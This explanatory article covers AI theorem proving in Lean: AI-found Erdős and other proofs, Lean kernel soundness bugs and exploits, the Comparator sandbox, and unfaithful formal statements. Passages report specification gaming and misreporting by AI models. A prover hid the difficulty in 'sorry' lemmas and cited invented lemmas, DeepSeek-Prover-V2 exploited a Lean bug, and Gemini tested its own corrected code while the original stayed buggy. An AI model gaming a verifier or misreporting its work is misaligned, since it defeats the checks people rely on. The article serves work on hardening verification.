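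Lean checks only whether a proof is complete, so it can't rank two unfinished attempts. In the full version, a cheaper language model compares seven attempts at a time, and the search continues mostly from the highest-rated ones. Wrong ratings can only slow the search down, because a finished proof still has to pass Lean and a separate checking program.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the system on 353 formal statements of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved nine. The nine include both parts of two problems, and two are variants of listed problems. Each solution cost a few hundred dollars in computing, not counting the cost of the 344 failures. After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture.

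One of the nine, Erdős problem 125, concerns a set A of the numbers that have only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (starting 0, 1, 3, 4, 9) and a set B defined the same way in base 4 (starting 0, 1, 4, 5, 16). The problem is whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B make up a positive share of all whole numbers. The original wording used only the word "density", which can mean several things. The system found a proof under one reading, and the team then changed the statement to "lower density", the lowest value that the share keeps coming close to as one counts further. The system solved that version too, proving that the lower density is zero.

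In questions of this format, the kernel can't rule out an answer that merely restates the question, so a person has to check the answer too. The Lean file for problem 125 has the form "answer ↔ the lower density is positive", where ↔ means that each side implies the other, and the system may fill in the answer. It filled in "False". If it had copied the right-hand side instead, the statement would have become "X ↔ X", and the kernel would have accepted a one-step proof.

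The failed attempts contained something like specification gaming. The model often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one helper lemma, which restated the target in slightly different words, and then used "sorry" instead of proving the lemma. Telling it not to do this didn't stop it. Other attempts relied on invented lemmas that the model described as known results. A tired reader might have missed either problem in an ordinary written proof, but in Lean each left a "sorry", so the attempt didn't count as a solution.

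A human check caught a different kind of failure in a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The system solved the problem for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The team used numerical experiments to find a possible counterexample to the complex version, formalized it, and had the system prove that it worked.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also had Gemini translate 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Before the system could attempt a conjecture, it had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence. A manual review confirmed that 44 of the conjectures it proved were translated correctly and had not been proved before. Three months later, Adamczewski (2026), in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, reported that the best general-purpose model had settled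 147 of the same 492. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because Adamczewski also counts Lean proofs of a conjecture's negation, and a mistranslation can make a conjecture false and easy to refute.

Specialized training seems to matter less than it did in 2024. A basic version of AlphaProof Nexus, with only the language model and Lean, also solved all nine Erdős problems, though it cost two to five times as much as the full version on two of the harder ones. Neither AlphaProof's tree search on its own nor the basic version with smaller language models solved any of them. The comparison favours the full version, because Tsoukalas and colleagues tested only problems that the full version had already solved.

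### Informal proofs formalized afterwards

A search can also look for a proof in ordinary mathematical language and translate it into Lean at the end. The verifier then doesn't guide the search, but it still determines whether the proof is accepted. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an early case from January 2026, in which GPT-5.2 Pro produced an informal argument and Aristotle, Harmonic's Lean system, turned it into a formal proof. The formal proof was so hard to read that the writeup's author used ChatGPT to extract a human-readable version.

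*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalizes finished research papers. Users give it the paper and a separate file with the exact statements to prove, so it can't weaken the theorems. It formalized all seven target theorems from two papers, covering four Erdős problems. An AI agent had solved one of these problems on its own, and the formal version of that paper took 8,513 lines.

The largest project of this kind formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had already proved. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the formalization, 13 million lines of code, in 11 days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalize the same theorem, compiled the code himself.

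### The proofs of late 2026

According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, in September 2026 and formulated its results fully in Lean. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists the formalized theorem as "Navier-Stokes forced blowup", a more specific name than the problem's usual one. It refers to a fluid under an outside force whose motion breaks down after a finite time.

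A month later OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. In the Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard warns readers to test such code before relying on it. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), he finds that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims to have proved Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the Lean code covered the main theorems. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were finished.

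The best-documented check is of a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which the number theorist Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced with Claude in November 2026. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some trivial ones (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note and no paper.

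The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis doesn't fit neatly into either kind of search. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a description of months of repeated work with Claude under an expert's guidance. Written versions of the proof existed, but they ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, so neither Claude nor Alpöge had to write it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Within about a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several kernels had accepted the proof. Reading the proof's 17 million lines would have taken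 years, but the people checking the statement only had to understand one definition and the definitions it depends on.

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and the kernel doesn't check for that. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the proof's ideas will take years.

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. It concerns two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants of large tables are easy to compute. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the new theorem rules out any similarly efficient method of computing permanents by addition and multiplication. Anthropic's proof shows that a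 table with n rows needs at least

exp(c (log n)^(4/3))

operations for some constant c > 0, when n is large. Any polynomial bound n^k equals exp(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows log n times any constant, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but still beyond every polynomial.

张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that Anthropic's Claude found a proof that VP ≠ VNP, wrote the paper and then translated the proof into Lean. The paper has 70 pages and the Lean version about 73,000 lines, while OpenAI's Lean version has about 440,000. 新智元 (2026), in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了*, points out that people still have to compare the theorem in Lean with the one in the paper. No mathematician had done this when Anthropic released the proof, according to Faisal (2026) in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's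 47-Year-Old Conjecture*.

The comparison takes care because small details can change what the theorem means. In some number systems 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus are the same, and the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute. A theorem that permanents are hard to compute in every number system would therefore be false. Anthropic's paper covers all of these systems, and a proof has to use a different polynomial to separate VP from VNP in them. Anyone checking the Lean statement has to confirm that it makes this distinction and uses the standard definitions of VP and VNP.

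## Errors in the verifier itself

The people who checked the Riemann proof could concentrate on a few definitions because they trusted the kernel to check the other 17 million lines. But in the summer of 2026, people showed several times that Lean's kernel could accept a proof of a false statement.

### What has to work

The most basic layer of a Lean proof's trusted base is the logic, meaning its rules and axioms. If they contradicted each other, even a flawless kernel could accept a proof that 0 = 1. Mario Carneiro proved that Lean's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory stays consistent when one assumes that certain very large infinite sets exist, a result covered by Broekhoff (2025). Few mathematicians worry about that condition. Some such condition is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

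The kernel's code also has to implement the rules correctly. Lean's official kernel is a C++ program that depends on Lean's runtime to manage memory and on the GMP library for arithmetic with large numbers. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the runtime counted the references to each piece of data with a 32-bit counter, which could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use the overflow to corrupt the kernel's memory and make it accept a false statement. GMP versions before 6.3.0 also gave wrong results in rare cases.

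A compiler turns the kernel's source code into machine code, so a compiler bug could undo a check in the source. A proof also depends on Lean's own compiler when it runs a compiled program and takes the result as an axiom. The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used a bug in a function that extracts part of a string. Trail of Bits found the bug while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

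Besides the compiler, the kernel depends on the operating system to stop other programs from tampering with it and on the hardware to execute instructions correctly. Random hardware errors are the easiest to deal with because they are unlikely to recur on another machine. Dozens of people largely ruled them out for the Riemann proof by compiling it on their own computers. But a design fault in a chip could mislead everyone who used that chip.

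### Small kernels and second opinions

Since the 1970s, people have tried to keep the trusted base small. Robin Milner's group at Edinburgh built a proof assistant called LCF and designed a programming language, ML, for it. In LCF, a theorem is a value of a special type, and ML lets only a few functions create values of that type. Each of these functions applies one rule of the logic. For example, one takes the theorems "P implies Q" and "P" and returns the theorem "Q".

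All other programs, including those that search for proofs, can get theorems only by calling these functions. A bug in a search program may make it crash or prove something useless, but can't make it produce a false theorem. HOL Light, a later system with the same design, has a kernel of about 500 lines, which a careful person can read in full.

Lean users can save a finished proof term and check it with a different kernel, written by someone else in another language. LCF kept no such record, so rechecking a theorem meant rerunning the program that proved it.

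A second kernel is useful if it rejects the invalid proofs that the first one accepts. If each kernel accepts one invalid proof in a million and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept a randomly chosen invalid proof about once in a trillion tries. However, people and search programs trying to get a proof accepted don't choose proofs at random, and they can build a single proof that uses a different bug in each kernel.

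### The bugs of 2026

In March 2026, a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 derived a falsehood seven times in Rocq and never in Lean's official kernel. This is only weak evidence that Lean was safer, because the model had more expert hints for Rocq.

On July 22, the Lean developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that a malicious program could use the bug to get any statement accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already get around the kernel's checks in more direct ways.

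Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's file contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

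The bug in Lean's kernel involved inductive types, which people define by listing the ways to build their members. A natural number, for instance, is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. Some definitions put the new type inside an existing one, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel checks these nested definitions through a helper type that it generates. The helper left out some parameters, so the kernel never checked the expressions in those positions. Lean's front end normally processes a definition first and would have caught an ill-formed expression there, but a program can bypass it and send a definition straight to the kernel.

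Nanoda did check those positions, but the old version had an unrelated bug that made it fail to verify a type's name in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof took an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted and put it in a position that Lean's kernel never checked.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers pushed a fix within an hour, and the corrected release came out the same day. This history comes from a post-mortem by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the implementation, not in Lean's theory. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the two bugs were found so close together, but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested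 that models had only recently become strong enough to find the Lean bug.

The August 21 release fixed several more kernel bugs, some of which OpenAI's internal models had found. One came from a shortcut in the test for whether two expressions are equal. The test was sound but incomplete, so it sometimes failed to recognize a true equality. The kernel grouped expressions it had found to be equal, so once it had found that A = B and B = C, it also accepted A = C, even if the direct test of A and C had failed.

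The extra answers were true, but the kernel could now return "no" and later "yes" for the same question. Two parts of a definition generated by the kernel could therefore be inconsistent, and an OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to construct two different proofs of a falsehood. Nanoda rejected both. A verifier can thus be unsound even if each of its answers about equality is correct, because its other parts may rely on those answers being consistent.

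A second kernel did not catch another bug fixed in the same release. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so its kernel must distinguish proofs from ordinary data, where 0 and 1 must stay different. When the kernel could not determine whether a type was a statement, it sometimes treated the type as if it were not one instead of stopping with an error. Nanoda, a kernel written by different people, accepted the same bogus proof.

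Lean4lean, a kernel that Carneiro and others are writing in Lean, probably doesn't have that bug. But it did have the one behind the Collatz "disproof", because its code for inductive types is a translation of the official kernel's.

### Comparator

The Lean developers recommend a tool called Comparator for checking any proof that may be malicious. The Lean Language Reference includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. Such proofs are dangerous because a Lean file can run arbitrary programs while it compiles. These programs could change the notation so that a theorem means something else, or alter other files on the computer.

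To use Comparator, somebody first writes a challenge file that contains the theorem with a "sorry" in place of the proof. The person or AI system with a proof then supplies a solution file. Lean's *Comparator* lists the steps that follow:

1. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, where a program can read any file but can write to only a few places.
2. It exports the results as plain data, so that no code from the solution can interfere with the rest of the check.
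3. It confirms that the theorem and every definition it depends on are the same in both files.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It gives the exported proof to Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, to other kernels.

This protects against much more than a kernel alone does, but the user still has to trust the challenge file, the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware. The sandbox has a known weakness, which Linux 7.1 is due to fix. Until then, a longer command in Comparator's instructions works around it.

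At least one kernel must also be right about the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug behind the Collatz "disproof" could be exploited even with Comparator, because the exported proof still contained the trick. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Lean now comes with five kernels, and Comparator's "paranoid" setting uses several of them.

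### The arena and the verified kernels

Breitner launched Lean Kernel Arena, a public arena for Lean kernels, in January 2026. It had five separate checkers by late February and 36 entries by late November, though some are variants of the same program. Entries include checkers written in COBOL and in the typesetting language TeX. The official kernel and nanoda reject all 97 invalid test proofs, while nine entries accept at least one.

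A perfect score doesn't prove that a kernel is sound because, as Dijkstra pointed out, testing can show that bugs exist but not that there are none. The test suite is more useful for catching old mistakes that reappear in new kernels. The arena also shows that checking a proof with a second kernel can add little computing time. The official kernel needs about 34 minutes to check Mathlib, and the fastest entry needs about one.

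The kernels may still share mistakes. Breitner (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Kernel Arena* that there is little specification beyond the official kernel's behaviour. People who write a new kernel therefore tend to match the official one, perhaps including its errors. New kernels written by AI agents, such as the one in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, may provide fewer independent checks than their number suggests if the agents learned from the same public code.

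Another approach is to prove that a kernel is correct. Kumar co-wrote Candle, a version of HOL Light proved correct down to its machine code. Candle uses HOL Light's logic, which is simpler than Lean's, so it can't check Lean proofs directly. Con-leche and con-ron are verified kernels for Lean, and lean4lean is partly verified. In the arena, con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict on nine of the 247 tests that have a right answer, and were correct on the rest.

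A correctness proof shows that the kernel follows a written specification of the logic. People still have to check that specification, and some other kernel has to check the proof. If Lean's official kernel checks it, a bug there could in principle let through a faulty proof that its replacement is correct. An honest author is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, and rechecking the proof with other kernels reduces the risk further.

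### Fewer lines or more kernels

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, responded to the Collatz affair in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on Machine Logic. He argues that Lean's kernel does too much. In Isabelle and HOL Light, programs outside the kernel construct inductive types and recursive functions from simpler notions. The kernel checks every step, so an error in one of those programs makes the construction fail. Lean and Rocq build these features into their kernels, where an error can produce a false theorem. Paulson acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that somebody could discover "a new and monstrous bug" tomorrow.

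De Moura's answer is to use many independent kernels. In the passages that skybrian quotes, he argues that checking with a second kernel still works, because the Collatz "disproof" needed two different bugs in two implementations. He adds that anyone relying on this must keep both kernels up to date.

The details of the bugs mostly support Paulson's position. The Collatz bug was in the code for inductive types, and OpenAI's two exploits also worked by making the kernel generate a faulty rule for an inductive type. An LCF-style kernel would not contain the code involved in either case. But Lean's users have built an enormous library on its present logic, and De Moura's approach of adding kernels doesn't require them to change it. His approach also copes with faults in the runtime and in GMP, which a smaller kernel could share if it used the same software.

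The two approaches can be combined. Breitner's lean-inductive-models is a step toward this. It translates inductive types into simpler forms and checks the translation. It caught both of OpenAI's exploits. In the arena, it took only about 7% longer than the official kernel to check Mathlib, so speed may not be a good reason to keep so much in the kernel.

In 2026 two formal-methods specialists bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result would pass Comparator and receive at least 48 hours of expert attention before anyone found the flaw. Both expect AI systems to find more bugs in Lean, but they disagree about whether experts could miss the flaw in such a proof for that long.

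### Has a search done this unasked?

Hulin, Trail of Bits and the people who ran the March search used AI to examine software. Their results show that AI systems can find such bugs, but not that a search rewarded only for accepted proofs will learn to exploit a kernel bug. Nobody appears to have documented that happening during training.

The closest known case involves DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model from DeepSeek. In May 2025, Rute reported that the model had learned to use a bug in Lean's front end. When a proof combined a certain tactic with a particular type mismatch, Lean 4.9.0 failed to report that the proof contained a "sorry" and never passed the proof to the kernel. At least three of the model's published solutions relied on this bug, one on miniF2F and two on Putnam problems.

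Nobody had asked the model to look for bugs, and Rute did not know whether anyone had been aware of this one before. The developers had already fixed it in newer versions of Lean. Comparator would have rejected the three solutions even in the old version, because it requires the kernel to accept the named theorem. In December 2025, Rute wrote that AI systems exploiting quirks of Lean had been rare so far but could become more common.

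The bugs that OpenAI reported in August are harder to classify. An OpenAI agent built two of the exploits after the company's models had found the bug, which suggests deliberate testing. The release notes don't describe how the models first found it, so one of them may have done so while trying to earn a reward for something else.

Even a rare kernel error can matter if the search almost never finds a valid proof. Suppose the kernel accepts every valid proof and one invalid proof in a billion. By Iyengar's formula, if one candidate in a million is valid, 99.9% of accepted proofs are valid. If only one in ten billion is valid, the share falls to about 9%. If the statement is false, every accepted proof is invalid, and a search that keeps running will eventually find one that the kernel accepts.

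People who train a prover could therefore include some statements they know to be false, and stop training if the kernel accepts a proof of one. They could also prevent the model from running its own programs inside Lean, since several of the 2026 exploits relied on passing the kernel something that ordinary Lean code can't express. That would not remove every risk, because DeepSeek-Prover-V2's exploit needed only an ordinary tactic.

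### A weaker claim

Even in the narrow sense that no invalid candidate gets accepted, a verifier "cannot be gamed" only if it is sound. Lean's official kernel was not sound in July 2026, and nobody can be certain that it is now. For the verifiers people use, we can claim only that a search must find a fault in the trusted base to get an invalid proof accepted.

How reassuring that is depends on the set-up. If a training run relies on Lean's messages alone, one bug in the front end is enough to let an invalid proof through, as happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2. If people use Comparator with several current kernels and a challenge file they trust, an invalid proof has to get past every kernel or break something they all depend on, such as the sandbox. Either is much harder than finding an input that 80 tests missed, but the Collatz "disproof" and the August bug in both Lean's kernel and nanoda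 show that two kernels are not always enough.

Saving proofs also lets people correct mistakes later. If someone finds another kernel bug next year, people can run the Riemann proof through the repaired kernels to find out whether it depended on that bug.

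## Formal statements that miss what was meant

Even a perfect kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. A formal statement is faithful if it means what its author intended. A proof of an unfaithful statement may be useless to the people who asked the question.

No verifier can certify that a formal statement is faithful to what was meant, because a verifier can compare only formal objects, and an intention isn't one. Someone could write the intention as a second formula and have a program compare the two, but people would then have to judge whether the second formula was faithful. A program can at most find evidence that something is wrong, such as an absurd consequence of the statement.

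### Subtraction that stops at zero

The square root of 2 is irrational, so no whole numbers x and y above 0 satisfy x² = 2y². Someone might put this into Lean as the claim that x² − 2y² is never 0:

```
theorem sqrt_two (x y : ℕ) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) :
    x ^ 2 - 2 * y ^ 2 ≠ 0 := sorry
```

Here ℕ stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negative numbers. Subtraction on ℕ has to return a natural number for every pair of inputs, so Lean's designers made it stop at zero, and 3 − 5 is 0. The theorem is therefore false. If x and y are both 1, then x² − 2y² is 1 − 2, which is 0 in Lean. A short proof of the opposite claim works:

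```
example : ∃ x y : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ x ^ 2 - 2 * y ^ 2 = 0 :=
  ⟨1, 1, by norm_num⟩
```

A hasty reader could take this for a proof that the square root of 2 is rational. The proof is valid, but the translation is wrong. Either writing x² ≠ 2y² or using the integers instead of ℕ would fix it.

Division causes similar trouble. In Lean, any number divided by zero is zero, so "some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is a theorem, with x = 0 as the example. People who work in Lean are used to these conventions, but a newcomer can write a statement that doesn't mean what they intended and get no error message.

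The type of a number matters too. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean, gives the example of asking a solver to fill in the right-hand side of "1 / 2 * 2 =". The type of the solver's answer determines the type of the whole equation. The equation is true if the solver writes 1 as a fraction, but it is also true if the solver writes 0 as a natural number, because division of natural numbers rounds 1/2 down to 0. The maintainers now fix the type of the answer in advance.

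### How often statements are wrong

Hubert and colleagues reported that AlphaProof's translator correctly formalized only 60% of its Olympiad test problems on its first try. Such problems are short and carefully worded, so research mathematics is probably harder to formalize.

People also make many mistakes in formal statements. Researchers had used miniF2F, the benchmark of school competition problems, for years when *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reported errors in about 40% of the benchmark's formal statements. Most of the problems were also simpler in Lean than in the competitions, so a prover could score well without being able to solve the original problems.

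The collection behind *Formal Conjectures* has 7,559 statements, 1,642 of which are open problems. Its contributors have corrected 291 unfaithful statements so far:

| Source of the error | Example | Corrected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's syntax | A misplaced bracket | 9 |
| Lean's definitions and conventions | Subtraction that stops at zero | 103 |
| Misrepresenting the text | A missing hypothesis | 140 |
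| A convention the text left unstated | "For all large enough N" | 23 |
| A slip in repeating the problem | "At most" left out | 15 |
| A mathematical error in the original | A missing upper bound | 1 |

One of the 103 concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean gives every polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients beyond the highest power that appears are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been true because there were none.

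The table counts only errors that somebody noticed. Errors that begin in the original text may be more common than the table shows, because they are the ones a Lean expert who doesn't know the field is least likely to notice.

An audit gives a better idea of the overall rate. The maintainers drew 100 statements at random from those that weren't open problems and later found that 14 were unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, four couldn't be proved as stated, and three were weaker than the original claim. The maintainers call 14% a lower bound. Half of the 100 were textbook facts, tests and other supporting statements, so the rate for research problems could differ. These errors got through even though the project requires a human review of every contribution.

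Compiling a statement is a very weak check of whether it means what was intended. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) cites several audits that found missing or added hypotheses in statements that compiled. Having several people review it is better but still fallible. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested translations of 227 statements from four textbooks, and Lean showed that a majority of the human reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful ones.

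Reviewers also need to agree on what counts as faithful. *Fyan* (2026) describes an automated audit of 300 formal statements that already had labels. The researchers then rechecked all 300 by a stricter rule and changed 56 labels. The new rule allowed a statement to differ from the text only by conversions a reader would see at a glance. Some statements originally labeled as acceptable were plainly wrong, including a false one that omitted the condition that a region be connected. Judged by the new labels, the automated audit missed 46 inconsistencies, each time recording a real difference as a permitted conversion.

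### Easy readings of Erdős problems

According to Quanta Magazine, Paul Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each for the Erdős Problems website. Erdős died in 1996, so Bloom couldn't ask him what he meant. AI systems have since found several interpretations that make the problems easy and that people had overlooked.

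In November 2025, Harmonic's system Aristotle proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean. The problem is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers of several given numbers. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether the proof was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was right.

Bloom then explained that the proof was correct but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which appeared in two little-known problem collections in 1997. Bloom judged it about as hard as a competition problem. The harder version came from a 1996 paper that Erdős wrote with three co-authors, and the proof didn't seem to help with it.

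Terence Tao wrote more bluntly, in a comment quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Nobody had noticed until Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, gave the problem to Aristotle, which solved it within hours. Bloom also thought that Erdős might have miswritten the harder problem, but called this speculation.

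The Lean statement had its own fault, an unintended extra hypothesis that could have made the theorem weaker than the problem. Aristotle's proof happened not to use this hypothesis, so the result held without it.

Problem 728 is easier to follow in detail. It asks how far a + b can exceed n when

a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!,

where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Read literally, it has a trivial answer. If b = n, both sides are a! n!, so the first always divides the second. The gap a + b − n is then just a, which can be as large as anyone likes.

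*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* recounts how GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle proved two versions of the problem in January 2026. On January 4, Kevin Barreto announced their Lean proof of the first version. People on the website's forum pointed out that the problem was vague, discussed what Erdős had probably meant, and agreed that the proof was a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle the version the forum had settled on, and Aristotle had a formal proof by January 6.

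The new theorem is much more demanding. For any ε between 0 and 1/2 and any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, there are infinitely many solutions in which a and b both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n and

C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n.

The upper limit on b rules out the trick of setting b = n.

Sometimes a prover exposes an easy, unintended reading of a problem before anyone announces a result. In a draft of problem 918, the task was to find an infinite graph in which every subgraph of a certain size needs exactly ℵ₀ colours (ℵ₀ is the smallest infinite number) to give connected points different colours. No such graph exists, because deleting all the connections from a subgraph leaves one that needs only one colour. Erdős and András Hajnal had asked for at most ℵ₀ colours in a 1968 paper, but Erdős left out "at most" in a 1969 paper. Commenters on the website pointed out the trivial solution, and AlphaProof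 found another for a version that doesn't allow connections to be deleted.

In problem 741, a proof by Tsoukalas and colleagues' system led people to change "density" to "upper density", as they had changed it to "lower density" in problem 125. The system then solved both corrected versions.

These systems had correctly proved the statements people gave them, but nothing in the Lean files indicated that Erdős had meant something harder. Experts corrected the record quickly because many people follow Erdős problems. A similar mistake in an obscure lemma might go unnoticed for years.

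Attempts to formalize a problem can also improve the original statement. For problem 978, about the values of a polynomial of degree k, these attempts showed that the question needed several more conditions, including that k is greater than 3 and isn't a power of two. The website now includes these conditions.

### Software with weak specifications

Most software has no community of experts to debate what a theorem should mean. If a language model writes both the program and the specification, perhaps nobody will read either closely. Reliable figures are hard to find on how often such specifications are weak or empty. Tan's Dafny examples are too few to give a rate, and their contracts came with the tasks.

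*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes how a valid proof can establish something other than what was meant. A badly chosen definition may accidentally make a theorem trivial. Someone might also prove that a translation from Python to Lean preserves the behavior of every program, but only by assuming that the program finishes. That assumption could make the theorem nearly useless.

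A model may also replace the program with a simpler one. In the post's example, an early version of Gemini received an insertion sort with a deliberate bug and a request to write tests based on the properties the code should have. Gemini corrected the sorting code, ran the tests on the corrected version, and reported that they passed, although the original code still had the bug.

One way to avoid this substitution is to translate the existing code automatically. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, did this for cryptographic code written in the programming language Rust. The code belongs to systems that let one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. The work has four steps:

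1. One of two tools, Aeneas or Hax, translates the Rust code into Lean.
2. People write a specification by hand or take one from a library of cryptographic definitions.
3. People and AI provers construct the proof.
4. Lean's kernel checks it.

One example is a function that helps reduce a large problem to a smaller one over several rounds. It sets the size of each reduction, subject to three limits: a fixed maximum, the distance to the final size, and the distance to the size at which the next input joins. In February 2026 an AI prover called Aleph proved, in two theorems, that the result never exceeds the fixed maximum or the distance to the final size.

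Klaus and colleagues explain that the security of later rounds depends on both bounds. But a function that always returned 0 would also satisfy both. Neither theorem covers the third limit, and the second theorem, as printed, applies only when no further input is due. The Rust code returns the smallest of the three limits, so it appears to be right, but both theorems would also hold for a version that ignored the third. A theorem that the result equals the smallest of the three would have ruled out that version.

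For another function, Klaus and colleagues proved the much stronger claim that the code computes the same thing as an established mathematical definition. This rules out a function that returns 0, but the proof needed substantial human work. They also report that people still had to design the specifications.

Translating code into Lean can introduce errors. An independent analysis found that Hax changes the meaning of some kinds of Rust code, so Klaus and colleagues used it only for simple functions where they considered it reliable. When a tool couldn't translate a function, they sometimes rewrote the function in a form the tool could handle. The proof then applies to the rewritten function, so somebody has to check that this version matches the code people run.

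### lean-zip

The verified compression library lean-zip comes with a proof that it recovers whatever it has compressed. The proof covers decompression only for files that lean-zip itself compressed. This leaves a large gap, because users also open files from other programs and from strangers, some of whom may be malicious.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* explains how an AI agent found the two faults outside the verified code. The blogger had removed all the theorems and documentation so the agent wouldn't give up on code it knew was verified. The agent ran 16 automated testers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 hostile files by hand.

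The first fault was in the part that reads ZIP archives. A ZIP file records how much compressed data it contains, and the agent found a 156-byte file in which the recorded size was several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The ordinary unzip program avoids this by comparing the recorded size with the actual size of the file.

The second fault was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, but it calculated the sum as a 64-bit number, which starts again from 0 after 2^64 − 1. If n was 2^64 − 1, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes. A program could then read far more data into that space than would fit, overwriting whatever came next in memory. Every version of Lean at the time had this fault.

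Neither fault contradicts the theorem, which doesn't cover archive files and describes the compression functions as Lean's logic defines them. The memory error occurred in the underlying C++ code. The verified code's clean record is also impressive, because compression software has a long history of memory errors.

But a user whose program crashes on a stranger's file won't care which part of it had a proof, especially after reading that lean-zip was "verified as correct end to end". That description covers more than the theorem proves. A further theorem could state that opening any file either succeeds or returns an error. Even this might not have prevented the crash, because theorems about Lean functions normally concern the values the functions return, and Lean's logic has no limit on memory.

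### What the remedies can miss

A simple safeguard is to prove some consequences that a correct definition should have. Tests and similar supporting facts make up 36.4% of the statements in *Formal Conjectures*. They help only if they include edge cases. In the example of the square root of 2, someone might check that x² − 2y² is 7 when x = 3 and y = 1, and 1 when x = 3 and y = 2. Both checks succeed because the error appears only when the answer should be negative.

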